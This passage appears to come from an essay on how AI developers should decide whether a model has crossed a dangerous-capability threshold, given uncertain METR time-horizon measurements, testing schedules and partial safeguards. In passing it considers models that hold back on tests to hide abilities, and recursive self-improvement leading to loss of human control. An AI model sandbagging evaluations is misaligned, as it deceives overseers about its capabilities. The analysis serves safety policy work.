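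Suppose the evaluator in the example had a similar forecast and was 95% sure it was within a factor of three of the true value. Combining the forecast with the test result raises the probability of a crossing from 9.8% to 16%. The developer should then treat the model as above the threshold even if the next test is only two months away. If the evaluator had instead forecast about 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, with the same confidence, the probability would be 0.9%, which is low enough to treat the model as below the threshold even with a year until the next test.

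Neither evaluator has made a mistake, and neither forecast is extreme. An evaluator who reports a probability should therefore also state the prior, so that readers can substitute their own.

Errors that the interval leaves out matter just as much. If noise in the task lengths had inflated the example horizon by as much as METR's correction suggests for Claude Opus 4.6, the middle of the distribution would fall by 36% and the probability of a crossing would fall to 1.3%. If poor elicitation had lowered the measured horizon instead, accounting for it would raise both.

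### When a wide interval is no reason for caution

Suppose the threshold is 16 hours instead of 40. The middle of the interval is then above the threshold, and the probability that the model has crossed it is 74%. Halving the interval's width raises that probability to 90%. Both figures are far above any cutoff in the table, so the developer should treat the model as above the threshold with either interval.

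Here the wider interval gives the lower probability, because widening an interval moves the probability towards 50% from whichever side it starts. If false negatives cost more than false positives, the cutoff is below 50%, so widening the interval can change a verdict from below the threshold to above it, but not the reverse. This can happen only when the middle of the distribution is below the threshold. If the two errors cost the same, the cutoff is 50% and the width doesn't affect the verdict.

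"The measurement is uncertain, so be careful" is therefore not a complete argument. In the example with the 40-hour threshold, the case for caution rests on four premises:

1. The harm from a missed capability grows with time.
2. The cost of a false alarm does not.
3. The developer discovers a missed capability late.
4. The safeguards prevent much of the harm.

### Does the harm from a missed capability compound?

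The harm from self-replicating agents could compound because copies can make more copies. Research automation could also compound if a system speeds up work on its successors, and they then speed up AI development further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. Faster development also leaves less time to put safeguards in place.

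How strong is this feedback? Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. Their calculation follows a loop with three steps:

1. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching the same ability with less training compute, adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
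2. Each extra point makes AI research more productive by some percentage, which is the least certain number in the loop.
3. A 1% increase in research effort eventually produces about a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The loop sustains itself if the original 1% comes back as more than 1%. This requires each index point to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. At 9%, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of a little under 0.6%, then one of about 0.3%, and so on until the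 effect fades.

This is fairly weak evidence against runaway acceleration so far. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, which would make the true figure even lower. They also think the figure has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may be too low for the newest models. At 15% per point, productivity doubles every five points. The Indian Express described a doubling in staff's self-reported gains. That would meet the condition if Anthropic's best internal model is less than five points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, though those self-reports are weak evidence.

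A July note from METR (2026), in which two of the co-authors discuss the paper, describes the calibration as "very loose". They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues list several things that might prevent one, including shortages of computing power for experiments, a lack of good data, and AI getting better at measurable optimisation but not at major discoveries.

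Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's later finding of a twofold speed-up to argue for compounding. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so she estimates that they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must be four to nine times as fast. She raises this figure to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

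At the last step in Cotra's argument, progress could either slow down or speed up further. If discoveries keep getting harder, the faster pace will last only if AI's help keeps growing, which Cotra expects as models improve. In a passage quoted by thezvi, METR sees "a significant risk" of even faster acceleration but says it may have missed important bottlenecks.

The best counterevidence is Naam's finding that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can complete has grown slowly. If harm depends on what agents can do in practice, it may take much longer than four months to double.

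But the verdict in the example doesn't depend on such fast growth. If the cost of a false negative doubled only once a year, it would equal the cost of ten false positives after 12 months, and the cutoff would be 9.1%, still just below the model's 9.8%. If the cost grew steadily, by its starting amount every four months, the cutoff after a year would be 4.8%. The verdict would change only if the cost barely grew. With no growth, the cutoff would stay at 17%, and the developer should treat the model as below the threshold however long the wait.

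### False alarms accumulate too

The second premise is the weakest as stated. An unnecessary safeguard causes losses every day it stays in place. Monitoring uses computing power, access controls slow researchers down, and a delayed release loses revenue. A long delay might also let a less careful competitor take the lead, and the harm from that could itself compound.

Suppose a false alarm costs one unit at first and another unit for every four months it lasts. After a year it costs four units, against 40 for a false negative. The cutoff rises from 2.4% to 9.1%, just below the model's 9.8%. If the cost of a false alarm doubled every four months as well, the ratio would stay at five to one and the cutoff at 17%, so the developer should then treat the model as below the threshold.

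The case for a low cutoff has to assume that losses from false alarms grow, but more slowly than the harm from missed detections. This seems reasonable for monitoring and security, which cost roughly the same each month and which a developer can remove once a better test shows the model is below the threshold. It is much less clear for a long pause in development, where the largest loss may come from the effect on competitors. A low cutoff is therefore easier to defend for monitoring and security than for a long pause.

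### How late the error comes to light

METR sometimes publishes a horizon measurement well after starting it, and it skips some releases. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. On 5 November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models as of mid-July, 16 weeks earlier, had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. At the growth rate in the example, the cost of a false negative nearly doubles in 16 weeks.

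A developer may notice unexpected abilities sooner than outsiders do, and without waiting for a scheduled test, because its staff use the models every day. This is a serious objection for research automation, where the signs would appear in the developer's own output. It is weaker for a model that hides what it can do, or for an ability that nobody has tried to use.

The example also assumes that the next test always finds the mistake. Suppose each test finds it only half the time. With a test every two months, the expected cost of a false negative rises from 7.1 to 12.1 times the cost of a false positive, because the harm sometimes continues through several tests. The cutoff falls to 7.7%, so the developer should treat the model as above the threshold after all. With a test once a year, the expected cost has no upper limit on these assumptions, because each further miss is half as likely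 but multiplies the cost by eight.

The two-month schedule justifies treating the model as below the threshold only if each test finds the mistake about two thirds of the time. Repeating the same tasks may not achieve that rate. If the model scored too low because the suite happened to contain tasks it finds hard, it will probably score too low again.

### Safeguards that only partly work

If safeguards did nothing, there would be no benefit in applying them to a dangerous system, and the probability of a crossing would be irrelevant. The cutoff can take this into account. Let *S* be the cost of the safeguards, *H* the total harm without them, and *s* the share of that harm they prevent. Safeguards are worthwhile when

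*p* > *S*/(*sH*)

In the example with a year until the next test, the harm is 41 times the cost of the safeguards. A false negative has a net cost of 40 times that amount, because the developer saves the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards prevent all of the harm, the cutoff is 2.4%, as before. If they prevent half, the cutoff is 4.9%. If they prevent less than about a quarter, the cutoff rises above 9.8%, and the developer should not apply them.

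The share depends on how well the safeguard matches the threat. Protecting a model's weights against theft and slowing research inside the company address different dangers, and neither reduces the danger that the other addresses. A policy that attaches one fixed package of safeguards to a threshold may therefore have a low cutoff for one danger and a high one for another.

### Does a low cutoff flag every model?

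A common objection to precautionary rules is that they flag everything, so the test no longer distinguishes between models. In the example, a 2.4% cutoff flags any model whose estimated horizon is above about 16 hours, although the threshold is 40 hours. If horizons double every four months, leading models reach 16 hours about five and a half months before they reach 40. With an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, the cutoff would flag them seven and a half months early.

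False alarms do real but limited harm. Older and smaller models still pass. If progress continues, a leading developer's models will eventually cross the threshold, so a false alarm mostly makes that developer pay for safeguards several months early.

The objection is much stronger if someone considers a false negative as bad as, for example, a global catastrophe. If a false negative is a thousand times as bad as a false positive, the cutoff is 0.1%, and no evaluation available today could support a probability that small. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a model is above the threshold but the test missed it, either because the model held back or because a poor scaffold hid its ability. Then even a very low score cannot bring the probability of a crossing below about 3%. Even the 2.4% cutoff would flag the model, and adding tasks of the same kind would not help.

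At that point the decision no longer depends on the score. The developer has to find stronger evidence against holding back, or use safeguards practical enough to apply to every leading model.

### More tasks or more runs

A developer that doesn't like the verdict can try to narrow the interval. The table shows how narrowing it would change the probability in the example if the middle stayed at 21.6 hours.

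| Change to the test | Probability of being above 40 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| Unlimited runs per task instead of six | 8.9% |
| Twice as many tasks | 3.4% |
| Four times as many tasks | 0.5% |

The second row uses the earlier example of 30 tasks, in which going from six runs to unlimited runs narrowed the interval by about 4%. Unlimited runs would change only the verdict for a test in four months, where the cutoff is 9.1%. Doubling the number of tasks is not quite enough to clear the model for a year, but quadrupling it is.

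New tasks would almost certainly also move the middle of the interval, possibly towards the threshold, so a developer cannot count on a larger test to clear a model. The developer can only estimate how much a larger test would reduce the expected cost of a mistake.

### What another test is worth

A test has value only if its result could change the decision. An evaluator can calculate that value in four steps:

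1. Work out the expected cost of the best decision available now.
2. List the results that the new test might give, and use the current distribution to estimate how likely each one is.
3. For each result, update the probability of a crossing, choose the cheaper decision and record its expected cost.
4. Average those costs, weighting each by the chance of the result, and subtract the average from the cost in step 1.

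The table applies this to a test that would halve the width of the interval. Costs are in units of one false positive.

| Time until the next scheduled test | Expected cost if the developer decides now | Expected cost after the extra test | Value of the extra test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 12 months | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

With a year to wait, the best decision without more testing is to treat the model as above the threshold. This is a false alarm 90% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.90, where 1 is the cost of a year of unnecessary safeguards. The extra test has about a 64% chance of clearing the model. It occasionally clears a dangerous one, but with those mistakes included, it still lowers the expected cost to 0.35. If a year of unnecessary safeguards costs $10 million, the test is worth up to about $5.5 million. A perfect test would be worth $9 million.

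With the 16-hour threshold, the same test would be nearly worthless, because it would have only about a 3% chance of clearing the model and so could save at most 3% of the cost of a false alarm. Tests are most valuable for models whose probability of crossing the threshold is close to the cutoff.

Halving the interval takes about four times as many tasks. Building tasks and timing people on them takes time, and METR describes it as "super expensive". If the current verdict is "above", the developer can keep the safeguards in place while it waits for the result, but if it is "below", any harm continues during the wait, and the evaluator should subtract that harm from the value of the test. Kinniment and colleagues describe difficulty in measuring the newest models, which will probably increase both the expense and the delay.

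### Testing sooner and leaving a margin

Bringing the next test forward limits how long a mistake can last, though it doesn't improve the present measurement. In the example, moving the test from 12 months away to two raises the cutoff from 2.4% to 12.4%, which changes the verdict without any new tasks. METR's roughly one thousand runs should in theory take only about a day. It is harder to write new tasks often enough for each test to have a good chance of finding what the last one missed.

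A developer can use the same cutoff to derive a *safety margin*, the distance between the official threshold and the estimate at which the developer acts. The table gives the lowest estimated horizon at which the developer in the example should treat a model as above the 40-hour threshold.

| Width of the interval | Next test in 2 months | Next test in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 23 hours | 16 hours |
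| Half as wide | 30 hours | 25 hours |

A fixed margin, such as "act at half the threshold", is easier to announce in advance and harder to argue with under commercial pressure. But it is right for only one combination of interval width and testing schedule. Acting at 20 hours would be too late for a developer with the wider interval and yearly tests, and too early in the other three cases.

These figures are for a single model. If capability doubles every four months, covering untested successors would require a further factor of 1.4 over two months, or eight over a year.

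### Applying safeguards in steps

A developer can apply some safeguards and not others, so the choice between treating a model as above or below the threshold is partly artificial. Suppose a first set of safeguards, such as closer monitoring and tighter access, accounts for 20% of the cost of the full package and prevents 60% of the harm. The remaining safeguards account for the other 80% of the cost and prevent the other 40% of the harm. Each set has its own cutoff, equal to its cost divided by the harm it prevents.

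| Time until the next test | Cutoff for the first set | Cutoff for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4.1% | 25% |
| 12 months | 0.8% | 4.9% |

If the probability of a crossing is 9.8% and the next test is two months away, the developer should apply the first set of safeguards and wait before applying the second. The expected cost is 0.52 units, compared with 0.79 for no safeguards and 1 for both sets. These totals include the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needed, so they differ from the costs of mistakes in the earlier table. If the next test is a year away, the developer should apply both sets.

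Introducing safeguards in steps also makes measurement errors less damaging. Under a single threshold, a small change in the estimate can switch all the safeguards on or off. With two sets, it usually changes only one, and the cheaper first set is already in place if the estimate is too low. The arrangement fails if the first set prevents much less harm than the developer thinks, or if the developer treats it as a permanent substitute for the second. A policy can guard against permanent substitution by setting in advance the probability at which the remaining safeguards begin and a deadline for a new test.
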